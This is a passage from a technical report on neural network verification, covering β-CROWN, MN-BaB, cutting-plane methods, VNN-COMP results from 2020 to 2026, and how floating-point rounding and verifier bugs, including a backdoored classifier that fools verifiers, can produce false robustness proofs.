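The first set is the slopes of the lower lines. DeepPoly sets each slope to 0 or 1 by comparing areas. β-CROWN allows any value α between 0 and 1 and adjusts it by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. For the duplicate neurons p and p′, whose difference is always 0, a slope of α for p′ gives an upper bound of 1 + 2|0.5 − α| on p − p′. Gradient steps can move α from DeepPoly's value of 0 to 0.5, which lowers the bound from 2 to 1.

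The second set consists of multipliers, written β, which bring the split decisions into the back-substitution. Suppose branch and bound has reached the case a ≤ 0 and b ≥ 0 in the small network, so that p = 0 and q = b. In DeepPoly's worked example, the next ReLU receives p − q, which in this case equals −b, or x₂ − x₁. Over the whole input square x₂ − x₁ can be as large as 2, although −b cannot be positive when b ≥ 0. β-CROWN adds β·b to the upper bound, with β ≥ 0. Since b is never negative in this case, the result is still an upper bound:

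p − q ≤ (x₂ − x₁) + β(x₁ − x₂) = (1 − β)(x₂ − x₁) ≤ 2|1 − β|.

Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary bound of 2, while β = 1 gives a bound of 0, which shows that the next ReLU is inactive throughout this case.

The multipliers also let the verifier detect cases that contain no inputs. If one split requires x₁ ≥ 0.5 and another requires x₁ ≤ −0.5, adding β(x₁ − 0.5) and β(−0.5 − x₁) lowers the upper bound by β. The bound falls without limit as β grows, so the verifier can discard the case. *Fast and Complete* (2020) had pointed out that branch and bound with a sound bounding method is not always complete, even if it goes through every possible case. A tool that relies on plain CROWN bounds cannot detect empty cases, so it needs an LP solver as a backup to be complete.

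Any α between 0 and 1 and any β ≥ 0 give a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after a few gradient steps without risking a false proof. *Beta-CROWN* also proves that, if the hidden neurons' intervals are fixed, the best choice of α and β gives the same bound as an LP over triangles for the same case. β-CROWN is therefore still subject to the single-neuron barrier within a single case. In practice it can give tighter bounds than such an LP because it also tunes the hidden intervals, which LP-based tools usually computed beforehand with a faster method. Tuning each hidden neuron's interval with its own slopes and multipliers would leave too many variables to optimise, so neurons in the same layer share them.

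### Many loose bounds against one precise bound

LP solvers are hard to run on a GPU, but back-substitution is mostly matrix multiplication, so β-CROWN can process many cases in one GPU batch. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared it with BaBSR, an older branch-and-bound verifier that solves an LP for every case. With the same rule for choosing splits, β-CROWN processed about 2,250 branches per second on a CIFAR-10 network called Base, while BaBSR processed about one every 2.3 seconds. The two ran on different hardware, but the roughly 5,000-fold difference would still be large after accounting for that.

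The full comparison covered three CIFAR-10 networks with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. β-CROWN used a better splitting rule here:

| Verifier | Base: time, timeouts | Wide: time, timeouts | Deep: time, timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% |
| ERAN | 806 s, 5% | 632 s, 9% | 546 s, 0% |
| β-CROWN | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% |

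ERAN's figures come from the 2020 competition. ERAN was far ahead of branch and bound that used linear programs (LPs) to compute its bounds, so splitting alone did not overtake it. Splitting became the better strategy once computing the bound for each case took little compute.

Branch and bound also makes better use of extra time, because each split makes one more ReLU exact. PRIMA's LP has one optimum, and if that optimum is too loose, running longer does not help. PRIMA can also use a MILP, but that is itself a form of branch and bound. On an MNIST network trained with adversarial examples, at ε = 0.3, DeepPoly-style bounds without splitting proved 1% of 200 images. β-CROWN proved 70.5%, averaging 21 seconds per image, and the upper bound from attacks was 76.5%. A verifier based on semidefinite programming, a relaxation typically tighter than linear ones, proved 43.4% and took more than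 20 hours per image.

These results fit the five-layer example of Mao and colleagues, which triangles can verify after two splits.

For small fully connected networks, β-CROWN relied on older methods. On the four that kPoly and PRIMA had used, Wang and colleagues had a mixed-integer solver tighten the bounds on hidden neurons for up to 80% of the time budget before splitting began, much as RefineZono does. They report more proofs than PRIMA on eight of the nine kPoly networks and a tie on the ninth, though the PRIMA team's doubts about β-CROWN's soundness on these networks also apply to these results.

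### PRIMA's constraints inside branch and bound

Splitting gets less effective as networks grow. If thousands of ReLUs are unstable, fixing one barely changes the bound, and each further level of splitting can double the number of cases. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues therefore combined splitting with PRIMA's joint constraints in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022). Their verifier, MN-BaB, came from the same ETH Zurich group as ERAN. It computes the joint constraints and uses them in every case, without an LP solver.

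It does this with a third set of multipliers, γ. In the small network the joint constraint is p + q ≤ 1 + (a + b)/2, so the quantity 1 + (a + b)/2 − p − q is never negative. MN-BaB can add γ times this quantity to the upper bound on y = p + q. For γ between 0 and 1, back-substitution then gives

y ≤ (1 − γ)(2 + x₁) + γ(1 + x₁) = 2 − γ + x₁ ≤ 3 − γ.

Gradient steps move γ from 0 towards 1, and the bound falls from 3 towards 2. At γ = 0.5 the bound already proves that y is at most 2.5, so no split is needed. Without the joint constraint, branch and bound needs two splits. Splitting on b settles the case b ≤ 0, where y is at most 2, but the bound for b ≥ 0 stays at 3 until the verifier also splits on a.

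MN-BaB also uses the multipliers to decide where to split. A large γ means the final bound depends heavily on the corresponding constraint. MN-BaB adds up the influence of the joint constraints that contain each neuron and splits the neuron with the highest total. A second rule divides this total by the computation the split would require. Splits in late layers require less because they leave the intervals of all earlier layers unchanged.

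Ferrari and colleagues measured the contribution of each part on two residual CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. ResNet6-B had stronger regularisation in training, which makes it easier to verify. The table gives the number of images proved out of the first 100, at ε = 1/255:

| Splitting rule | Joint constraints | ResNet6-A | Time | ResNet6-B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no splitting | no | 30 | 0.4 s | 58 | 0.7 s |
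| no splitting | yes | 39 | 13 s | 61 | 4 s |
| BaBSR's rule | no | 42 | 247 s | 61 | 78 s |
| BaBSR's rule | yes | 47 | 213 s | 63 | 66 s |
| constraint scores | yes | 51 | 186 s | 65 | 52 s |
| constraint scores and cost | yes | 55 | 171 s | 67 | 38 s |
| attack upper bound | | 75 | | 71 | |

On ResNet6-A, joint constraints without splitting verified nearly as many images as splitting without joint constraints, in about a nineteenth of the time. Adding them to branch and bound reduced the number of cases by a factor of 100 to 1,000 but verified only five more images, partly because each case takes longer to bound. The new splitting rules then verified another eight. Much of the benefit of PRIMA's constraints here therefore came from using them to choose where to split.

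The comparison with ERAN is less one-sided than the title of this section suggests. ERAN ran PRIMA together with a partial MILP encoding. MN-BaB ran with two splitting rules, and the table shows whichever proved more:

| Data | Network | ε | ERAN | ERAN time | MN-BaB | MN-BaB time | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ConvSmall | 0.12 | 73.2% | 38 s | 71.0% | 21 s | 73.2% |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 0.3 | 78.6% | 6 s | 78.3% | 21 s | 78.6% |
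| MNIST | ConvSuper | 0.18 | 0.5% | 142 s | 19.2% | 86 s | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmall | 2/255 | 47.2% | 54 s | 46.1% | 16 s | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 2/255 | 48.2% | 128 s | 51.5% | 37 s | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet6-A | 1/255 | 45% | 115 s | 55% | 171 s | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet6-B | 1/255 | 66% | 49 s | 67% | 38 s | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet8-A | 1/255 | 11% | 363 s | 23% | 371 s | 70% |

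(The residual networks were tested on 100 images and the others on 1,000.)

ERAN decided every image on two of the MNIST networks and all but nine on the CIFAR-10 ConvSmall. Ferrari and colleagues call this perhaps surprising, and conclude that these networks have become too easy as benchmarks for new verifiers. ERAN fell behind on the networks where a MILP is too slow. In their abstract, Ferrari and colleagues report relative gains of up to 28%. This matches the result on ResNet8-A, where MN-BaB verified 23 images and β-CROWN verified 18. Both left about half of the images undecided.

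### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is a linear inequality that every real solution of a problem satisfies but some false solutions of its relaxation violate. For example, the joint constraint p + q ≤ 1 + (a + b)/2 removes the false solution p = q = 1.5 but no real ones. Mixed-integer solvers have long generated such inequalities to shorten their searches.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which extends β-CROWN's back-substitution to arbitrary cutting planes. A mixed-integer solver generates the cuts, and the GPU handles bounding and splitting. PRIMA's constraints link the inputs and outputs of a few neurons in one layer, whereas GCP-CROWN accepts any linear inequality that a solver finds. The paper suggests that cuts designed for verification could be stronger and faster to compute than those from the general-purpose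 solver.

GCP-CROWN became part of α,β-CROWN, which beat MN-BaB in VNN-COMP 2022 by 1,274.9 points to 1,017.5. Those scores are for whole tools, so they don't show whether cuts from a solver are better than PRIMA's constraints.

### Joint bounds for two or three neurons

Marabou, a verifier built around the Reluplex procedure, normally tightens its bounds with DeepPoly before and during the search. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz add joint bounds only before the search. Their method uses a score adapted from a rule for choosing splits to pick the layer where the ReLUs seem to matter most, then selects the two or three highest-scoring neurons in that layer.

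It does not compute a convex hull for them. It fixes the direction of each new inequality in advance and searches only for the smallest valid constant. For the small network, one of these inequalities is

(p − 0.5a) + (q − 0.5b) ≤ d.

The single-neuron upper lines give d = 2. To improve on this, the method bounds the left side separately in each of the four cases:

| Case | Left side | Largest value |
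|---|---|---|
| a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 | x₁ | 1 |
| a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0 | x₂ | 1 |
| a ≤ 0, b ≥ 0 | −x₂ | 1 |
| a ≤ 0, b ≤ 0 | −x₁ | 1 |

The weakest of the four is valid everywhere, so d = 1. kPoly gets the same joint constraint from an exact hull, and PRIMA gets it from an approximate one. The number of inequalities to compute rises from four for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four, which is why Shmuel and Katz stop at three. An LP then uses the new inequalities to tighten the bounds on all neurons, and the procedure can repeat up to ten times before the search begins.

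They tested 344 robustness queries on fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes per query on two processor cores. A third version of Marabou computed joint bounds for nearly all neurons:

| Network | Queries | Base Marabou | Joint bounds for a few neurons | Joint bounds for nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| LeakyReLU 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
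| LeakyReLU 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| LeakyReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The partial method solved 49% more queries than base Marabou and averaged 619 seconds per solved query, against 751 for base Marabou. Two thirds of the gain comes from one network, the LeakyReLU 8 × 100, and the last four networks were tested on only one image each. Base Marabou was faster on many easy queries because they didn't need the extra bounds.

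These results support using joint bounds to prepare for branch and bound, but base Marabou is a weak baseline by current standards. It finished fifth in the 2021 competition and seventh in 2022, and it did not compete in 2025 or 2026.

### ERAN in the competition, 2020 and 2021

The first VNN-COMP, in 2020, was a friendly event at which teams ran their own tools and reported the results. ERAN took part, and its times on the three CIFAR-10 networks above come from that event. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes a more formal contest, in which the organisers ran all 12 tools themselves on rented Amazon servers. Each team could choose a machine with or without a GPU at about the same price.

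A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, or 1 point if a simple attack could find the counterexample. The two fastest tools on each query got small bonuses, and tools lost points for wrong answers. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100, which gave small benchmarks the same weight as large ones. There were eight scored benchmarks, so the maximum total was 800.

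α,β-CROWN won with 779.7 points, ahead of VeriNet with 705.0. ERAN shared third place with OVAL, a GPU verifier from Oxford, because their order depended on how the organisers accounted for start-up time. ERAN used the GPU on some benchmarks and only the CPU on others. If the organisers subtracted a single start-up time for each tool, ERAN had 581.1 points and OVAL 582.0. If they measured the two modes separately, ERAN had 643.4 and OVAL 581.8.

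ERAN's team blamed hardware for part of the gap to the leaders. ERAN computes its first bounds on a GPU with GPUPoly and solves its LPs and MILPs on a CPU, so it needs both to be strong. On the Amazon machine with a GPU, one slowed down the other. The α,β-CROWN team also described that machine's CPUs as weak. ERAN's arithmetic slowed it further, because it guards against rounding errors and can be up to 64 times slower than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

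Hardware doesn't fully explain the results, since VeriNet finished second without a GPU. It combines linear bounds with an LP and then splits the cases that stay undecided. ERAN used the same level of precision for every query in a benchmark, so it could fail to prove a property that a more precise setting would have proved in the time remaining. Branch and bound doesn't need a fixed level of precision, because it keeps refining until it succeeds or runs out of time.

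### The field from 2022 to 2026

In 2022 the ETH Zurich group entered MN-BaB instead of ERAN and finished second of 11. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) note in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* that the top three tools all used GPUs, linear bounds and branch and bound. The three found nearly the same number of counterexamples (227 for α,β-CROWN, 227 for MN-BaB and 228 for VeriNet), but α,β-CROWN produced 723 proofs, compared with 585 for MN-BaB and 526 for VeriNet.

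| Year | First | Second | Third | Entry from the ERAN group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet | ERAN and OVAL | ERAN |
| 2022 | α,β-CROWN | MN-BaB | VeriNet | MN-BaB |
| 2025 | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | none |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | none |

The seven tools listed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) don't include ERAN or MN-BaB. NeuralSAT, the runner-up, uses a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When a combination of splits leads to a contradiction, it records the combination so the search doesn't repeat it. α,β-CROWN had a new method for discarding parts of a case that it had already proved safe. Its team reports that this cut both the size of the problem and the running time by more than half on networks that certify the stability of controllers.

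The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in its regular track, with 3,373 queries. Speed bonuses had gone, so only the number of correct answers within the time limit counted, minus penalties. The maximum was 2,400 points. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give these results, among others:

| Place | Tool | Score | Queries solved | Of these, proofs |
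|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 |

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT also took the first three places in the extended track, which consists of six benchmarks that fewer teams had voted for. There α,β-CROWN scored the full 600 points.

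Vibecheck was a new tool that a team at Stony Brook University made in two months, with the AI coding tool Claude Code writing most of it. Vibecheck combines most of the techniques in this history, including zonotopes, tuned slopes, MILP, and branch and bound on a GPU. It came within 3% of the score of a tool that several universities had developed for more than five years. The methods are evidently documented well enough that the engineering is no longer much of an obstacle.

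The best tool on a benchmark gets 100 points even if it leaves many queries undecided, so near-perfect scores do not mean that verification is close to solved. In one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen took six image classifiers trained to be verifiable and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries. On the most accurate network, a wide CIFAR-10 classifier that gets 85% of images right, it timed out on 14%.

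### DeepPoly bounds and zonotopes in current verifiers

ERAN has left the competition, but nearly every verifier in it computes bounds the way DeepPoly does. α,β-CROWN is built on CROWN's bounds, which are equivalent to DeepPoly's. OVAL's 2021 entry used the bounds from β-CROWN, and nnenum, a CPU-based verifier, has since added bounds of the same kind.

SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much these bounds can prove without branch and bound. Kaulen entered it as a deliberately minimal tool that runs an attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with tuned slopes, and never splits. It produced 544 proofs, 27% of α,β-CROWN's total. The gap isn't all due to branch and bound, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU and produced results on fewer benchmarks. Still, bounds from 2018 and 2020 settle a fair share of the queries that teams now propose as tests.

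None of the 13 teams in 2026 describes its tool as using PRIMA's own contribution, its constraints on several neurons at once. α,β-CROWN gets constraints of this kind from GCP-CROWN and a later cutting-plane method called BICCOS. Like ERAN, though, it computes good starting bounds and then gives smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver.

Some verifiers still use zonotopes, the oldest part of the family, directly. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, computes with several zonotope domains and adds branch and bound, splitting on inputs for small problems and on ReLUs for larger ones. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, sends batches of zonotopes through the network on a GPU and splits inputs and neurons at the same time. After each pass, it narrows the part of the input region that could still contain a violation, so later passes can focus there.

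The 2026 competition introduced a specification format that allows properties involving two networks or two runs of the same network. According to its team, PyRAT can handle these properties because its zonotopes can relate the inputs and outputs of one run to those of another.

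## Whether a certificate holds for the deployed network, 2020 to 2026

Most verifiers, including those at the top of the competition, treat a network as a function on the real numbers. The deployed network computes with floating-point numbers, which keep about 7 significant decimal digits in single precision and about 16 in double precision, and it rounds after almost every operation. A property proved for the real-number function can therefore fail for the deployed network. The proof can also be wrong because the verifier rounds too or has a bug in its code.

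### Rounding and the order of addition

Over the real numbers, (10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ and (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 both equal 1. In double precision, neighbouring numbers near 10¹⁷ are 16 apart, so 10¹⁷ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁷ and the first expression gives 0, while the second still gives 1. The effect is much smaller with numbers of ordinary size. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 when added from the left and 0.6 when added from the right.

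A neuron may add hundreds of products, and the order of addition, which affects rounding, depends on the processor and the software library. The resulting differences usually don't matter. The small network used throughout this report has a margin of 0.5, and rounding changes y by less than a millionth even in single precision. Rounding can matter if the margin is tiny or if someone chooses the weights to make the errors large.

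### Outward rounding and ERAN's exemption

A verifier that ignores its own rounding errors can exclude values that a neuron produces. For a ReLU with an input between −2 and 1, DeepPoly's upper line is (x + 2)/3. A verifier that kept only three decimal digits would store the slope as 0.333 and compute the constant as 2 × 0.333 = 0.666. At x = 1, the line would give 0.999, which is below the ReLU's output of 1.

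DeepZ prevents this by rounding its intervals outward, as does DeepPoly. Here the slope would be [0.333, 0.334], and the upper end gives 1.002 at x = 1, which is slightly loose but safe. The verifier PyRAT has a similar mode, which runs only on a CPU and which users can switch off for speed (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024, *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*).

According to ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, ERAN is sound under floating-point arithmetic except for the LP and MILP solver in RefineZono and RefinePoly. PRIMA runs as part of RefinePoly, so the exception also applies to PRIMA's final linear program.

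The exemption matters only for proofs that DeepPoly or GPUPoly can't find alone. On the MNIST 5 × 100 network, these make up about two thirds of PRIMA's proofs. They may be correct, but they are safe only if the solver's errors are smaller than the margins.

For a linear program, a verifier could in principle remedy this fairly simply by recomputing the bound from the solver's dual solution with outward rounding. A MILP is harder because the verifier would have to repeat the calculation for every case in the solver's search.

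### Wrong proofs on ordinarily trained networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for false proofs from MIPVerify, the MILP verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built. They used one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 network, both trained against PGD attacks and with an extra penalty that makes verification faster. For each test image, they

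1. darkened the image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, so that changing the brightness factor by a further 10⁻⁷ would make the proof fail;
2. used MIPVerify to find the allowed image that came closest to changing the class;
3. made tiny random changes to that image, of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel at a time, until the running network misclassified it.

They ran the attack on 32 images from each dataset and on five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library:

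| Convolution method | MNIST, false proofs | CIFAR-10, false proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, CPU | 2 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| PyTorch default, CPU | 3 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Matrix multiplication, GPU | 1 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| Implicit matrix multiplication, GPU | 3 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Winograd, GPU | 7 of 32 | 25 of 32 |

In total, 82 of the 320 attempts succeeded. The Winograd method, which saves time but has larger rounding errors, was the most vulnerable. The weights are the same in every row for a given dataset, so a certificate may hold for a network on one machine and fail on another.

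The attack always succeeded when the remaining margin between the class scores was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, and the largest margin it overcame was 0.00032. Jia and Rinard had to search for images with margins this small.

They also tested CROWN, whose ReLU bounds are equivalent to DeepPoly's. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Its bounds were too loose to prove anything so close to the boundary, which protected it from rounding errors.

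Jia and Rinard had to build a network for their attack on CROWN. One of its neurons should never activate, but its input comes so close to zero that rounding can push it above zero. CROWN proved that the neuron stays inactive, but the attack activated it in all five implementations. The decision depended on a difference of 10⁻⁷, but a final layer could multiply the scores by 10⁷ to make the margin look normal.

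Jia and Rinard did not test ERAN, but they say that DeepZ and DeepPoly account for rounding in networks that compute each neuron as a direct sum of products. They say it should be possible to extend this to methods such as Winograd, but nobody had studied how well that would work.

### A backdoor that verification missed

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, showed that rounding can hide much more than a narrow margin. Their simplest network takes one input x between 0 and 1 and computes

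A = ReLU(x − 0.5)

B = ReLU(1 − 3A)

C = ReLU(10¹⁷·B − 10¹⁷ + 1).

For x up to 0.5, B is 1 and C is 1. For almost every larger x, C is 0. The value of C determines the network's class, so both classes occur. But if a solver adds the 1 before the two large terms cancel, it gets C = 0 everywhere and reports only one class. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets the right value.

MIPVerify gave the wrong answer for every setting Zombori and colleagues tried, with each of three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK). A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to spot, so they also spread it over 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers, a typical weight is just above 2. MIPVerify still missed the second class in more than 92% of the networks, and in all of those where the product of the weights was larger than 2⁵⁴.

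They then used this construction as a switch inside an MNIST classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to its predicted digit. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, but the verification region allowed changes of up to 0.1, so no image should have passed. MIPVerify reported an error of 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

They also tried other verifiers, including ERAN. They ran its RefinePoly method with the MILP option on 980 images that the network classifies correctly, and it wrongly declared 33 safe and returned "failed" for the rest. The verifier nnenum wrongly declared 180 of the 980 safe, and Neurify did so for all 1,000 images it received. ReluVal, which relies on interval arithmetic, was not fooled by the simple network but could not process the convolutional one.

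Zombori and colleagues describe these extra tests as preliminary, and they could not exactly reproduce DeepPoly's published results on the original network. The tests don't show which part of RefinePoly failed, but the solver is the likely cause because the SRI Lab exempts it. The tests did not include PRIMA, but it relies on the same kind of solver.

A simple defence against this particular attack is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion, which left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11%. The two huge terms then no longer cancel, and they differ by millions instead of 1. In about half the cases this disables the backdoor permanently. In the other half the backdoor still works, but MIPVerify can detect it, and in one such test it did so on 98.3% of the images.

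When the trigger was a single pixel, ordinary attacks also did better than verification. PGD found the backdoor on more than 30% of images, and a second attack found it on more than 90%. Both attacks failed when the trigger was a pattern of several pixels.

### When the verifier makes no numerical error

Verifiers that compute linear bounds with outward rounding don't have the solver's weakness. In 2025, however, researchers described networks that exploit the difference between the real-number function and the computation the deployed network performs. These networks can behave as verified on some systems but flip their classes on another. The researchers argue that this misleads every sound verifier they know of, which would include DeepZ and DeepPoly.

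The example with 10¹⁷ shows how this can happen. Suppose a verifier computes (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 with outward rounding. Every step is exact, so the verifier gets the interval [1, 1], which is correct for the real numbers. A deployed network that adds the 1 first still outputs 0. If the verifier had also added the 1 first, outward rounding would have given [0, 16], which contains both 0 and 1.

A verifier would therefore have to allow for every order of addition that the deployed network might use, and Zombori and colleagues point out that a parallel sum can have exponentially many. Jia and Rinard warn that running a network in a lower precision such as bfloat16 can also invalidate a guarantee. They recommend stating which implementations a sound verifier's results cover.

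Another option is to remove the rounding differences from the network. If all activations are multiples of one fixed step and all weights are multiples of another, every exact sum is a multiple of the two steps' product. If that product is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding each sum to the nearest multiple gives the exact result on any machine. This requires a quantized network, whose outputs may differ from the original's. The zonotope analysis of Debbas and colleagues can bound that difference.

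Tools made for ordinary software can also verify the network's code directly. *NeuroCodeBench 2.0* is a set of 912 such verification problems, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight tools with a limit of 900 seconds per problem. About 11% of the verdicts were correct, 3% were wrong and the rest were inconclusive. Most of the wrong verdicts were false alarms, and only PeSCo produced false proofs, ten in total. These tools model the actual arithmetic, but they are still far from replacing verifiers such as ERAN.

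### Bugs and the competition's penalty

A verifier's code can have bugs even if its method is sound. The competition discourages such bugs with a large penalty for wrong answers. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, and the same rule applied in 2026. If every error were detected, guessing that a property holds would raise a team's expected score only if the team was more than 93.75% sure.

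But some errors go undetected, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and treat a proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. These results were later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver, according to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024).

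Zhou and colleagues therefore built a benchmark with known answers. They pick a random altered image inside the allowed region and train the network to misclassify it by a small margin. They also train the network to resist attacks everywhere else, so a verifier can't find the planted image with a quick search. They discard any case that a stronger attack can solve, and mix in ordinary images so that developers can't assume every property is false.

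The SoundnessBench benchmark has 26 networks and 206 planted counterexamples. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Two of these placed first and second in the 2025 competition, which used SoundnessBench that year and again in 2026.

Rounding also complicates the check on counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that violated the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property that another correctly refuted. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to satisfy the specification exactly and ran every network in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that reported the counterexample gets full points, but the result doesn't count against tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because results in borderline cases can still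 change with the details of the computation.

### Checking the rules automatically

Researchers normally prove by hand that a new abstract transformer is sound. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2024), in *ConstraintFlow*, introduced a language in which a method such as DeepPoly takes a few dozen lines instead of thousands, along with an automatic soundness check for networks of bounded size. (The first author is Avaljot Singh. Gagandeep Singh, who led the work on DeepZ and DeepPoly, is a co-author.)

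The same group extended the check to networks of any architecture with ProveSound, described in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025). For each rule, ProveSound uses a logic solver to check whether any input could satisfy the bounds before the operation but violate the bounds after it. If a programmer forgot the constant in DeepPoly's upper line and wrote it as ux/(u − l), the solver could find a violation, because with l = −2 and u = 2 the line would give 1 at x = 2, where the ReLU outputs 2.

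Back-substitution is harder to check because the number of steps depends on the network. The DeepPoly specification includes a condition that must hold at every step. For a lower bound, for example, the current expression must never exceed the neuron's value. If a single step always preserves this condition, any number of steps will too. ProveSound represents the relevant part of an arbitrary network with symbols, so it doesn't have to repeat the check for each architecture.

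This checks DeepPoly's mathematics but not ERAN's code, which is a large program in general-purpose languages. Scepter, which Singh and colleagues used to run DeepPoly on 13.6 million neurons, comes closer to checking the code because it generates the running program from a ConstraintFlow specification. They prove that this program computes the same bounds as the general version, but only in exact arithmetic, so rounding can still make a checked rule give a wrong bound.

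### Do the failures need contrived networks?

These failures arguably have little to do with normal use. Jia and Rinard needed images extremely close to the decision boundary, and Zombori and colleagues needed a network with two huge terms that cancel. A user could verify a slightly larger radius than necessary, or require a minimum margin between the scores.

A buffer is a reasonable answer to rounding errors for developers who verify their own networks. CROWN's loose bounds gave it one by accident, and these experiments give no evidence that rounding often produces false proofs on unmodified test images. But the buffer has no guaranteed size. Jia and Rinard reject buffers as a general solution, partly because a network's scores can be scaled to any size.

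The 2025 attack also needs a specially built network, so it doesn't refute the reply for developers who trust their own training. But it shows that more than tiny margins are at risk, because the network can switch to a different class. The attack matters when a regulator or customer verifies someone else's network, since the supplier chooses the weights and may also control how the network runs.

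The reply doesn't apply to software bugs. In 2023, Marabou produced false proofs on a regular competition benchmark that nobody had designed to fool it. SoundnessBench uses specially trained networks, but only to expose bugs that could also affect proofs about ordinary networks.

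## How ERAN and PRIMA serve as baselines

ERAN last entered the competition in 2021, but researchers were still comparing new methods with it in November 2026. It became a standard baseline early. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) names ERAN and Neurify as the state of the art among its four verifiers, and describes a modified ERAN for networks that output a number instead of a class. Researchers have kept using ERAN as a baseline partly because it is convenient, and the significance of outperforming it now depends on which part of ERAN a paper uses and how.

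### What the SRI Lab released

ERAN's code is open, and a single command-line option selects DeepZ, DeepPoly, RefineZono or RefinePoly, which includes PRIMA. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab also distributes 66 trained networks, 33 for MNIST and 33 for CIFAR-10. The networks have between 110 and about 967,000 units, and 24 of them use sigmoid or tanh. The code comes with the first 100 test images of each dataset, and with the ACAS Xu networks and their properties. Researchers can therefore rerun an experiment on the same networks and images and compare their results with the tables in the documentation.

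ERAN also covers image changes other than small changes in brightness. For geometric transformations such as rotation, it works with DeepG, a 2019 method from the same lab. ERAN can compute the transformed images itself or read ones that DeepG has prepared. A separate option handles vector field deformations, which move pixels instead of changing their values. The user sets how far each pixel may move and, if the deformation should be smooth, how much the movements of neighbouring pixels may differ. DeepPoly can verify networks against these deformations with or without joint constraints.

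The documentation asks researchers to compare with ERAN instead of AI2, because ERAN includes everything AI2 did. This is sensible, since its DeepZ analysis is faster and more precise than AI2. But ERAN now covers analyses that differ greatly in precision, so a comparison with it means little unless the paper names the analysis and its settings.

### DNNV and the problem of file formats

In 2021, running several verifiers on the same problem took a lot of programming. Reluplex used its own network format and hard-coded its properties. Other tools read ONNX, a common file format for networks, but each supported a different set of its operations. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) reports that ERAN supported 22 ONNX operations, compared with 15 for nnenum and 12 each for Marabou and VeriNet. ERAN could therefore read networks that the others could not, which made it a practical choice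 for comparisons.

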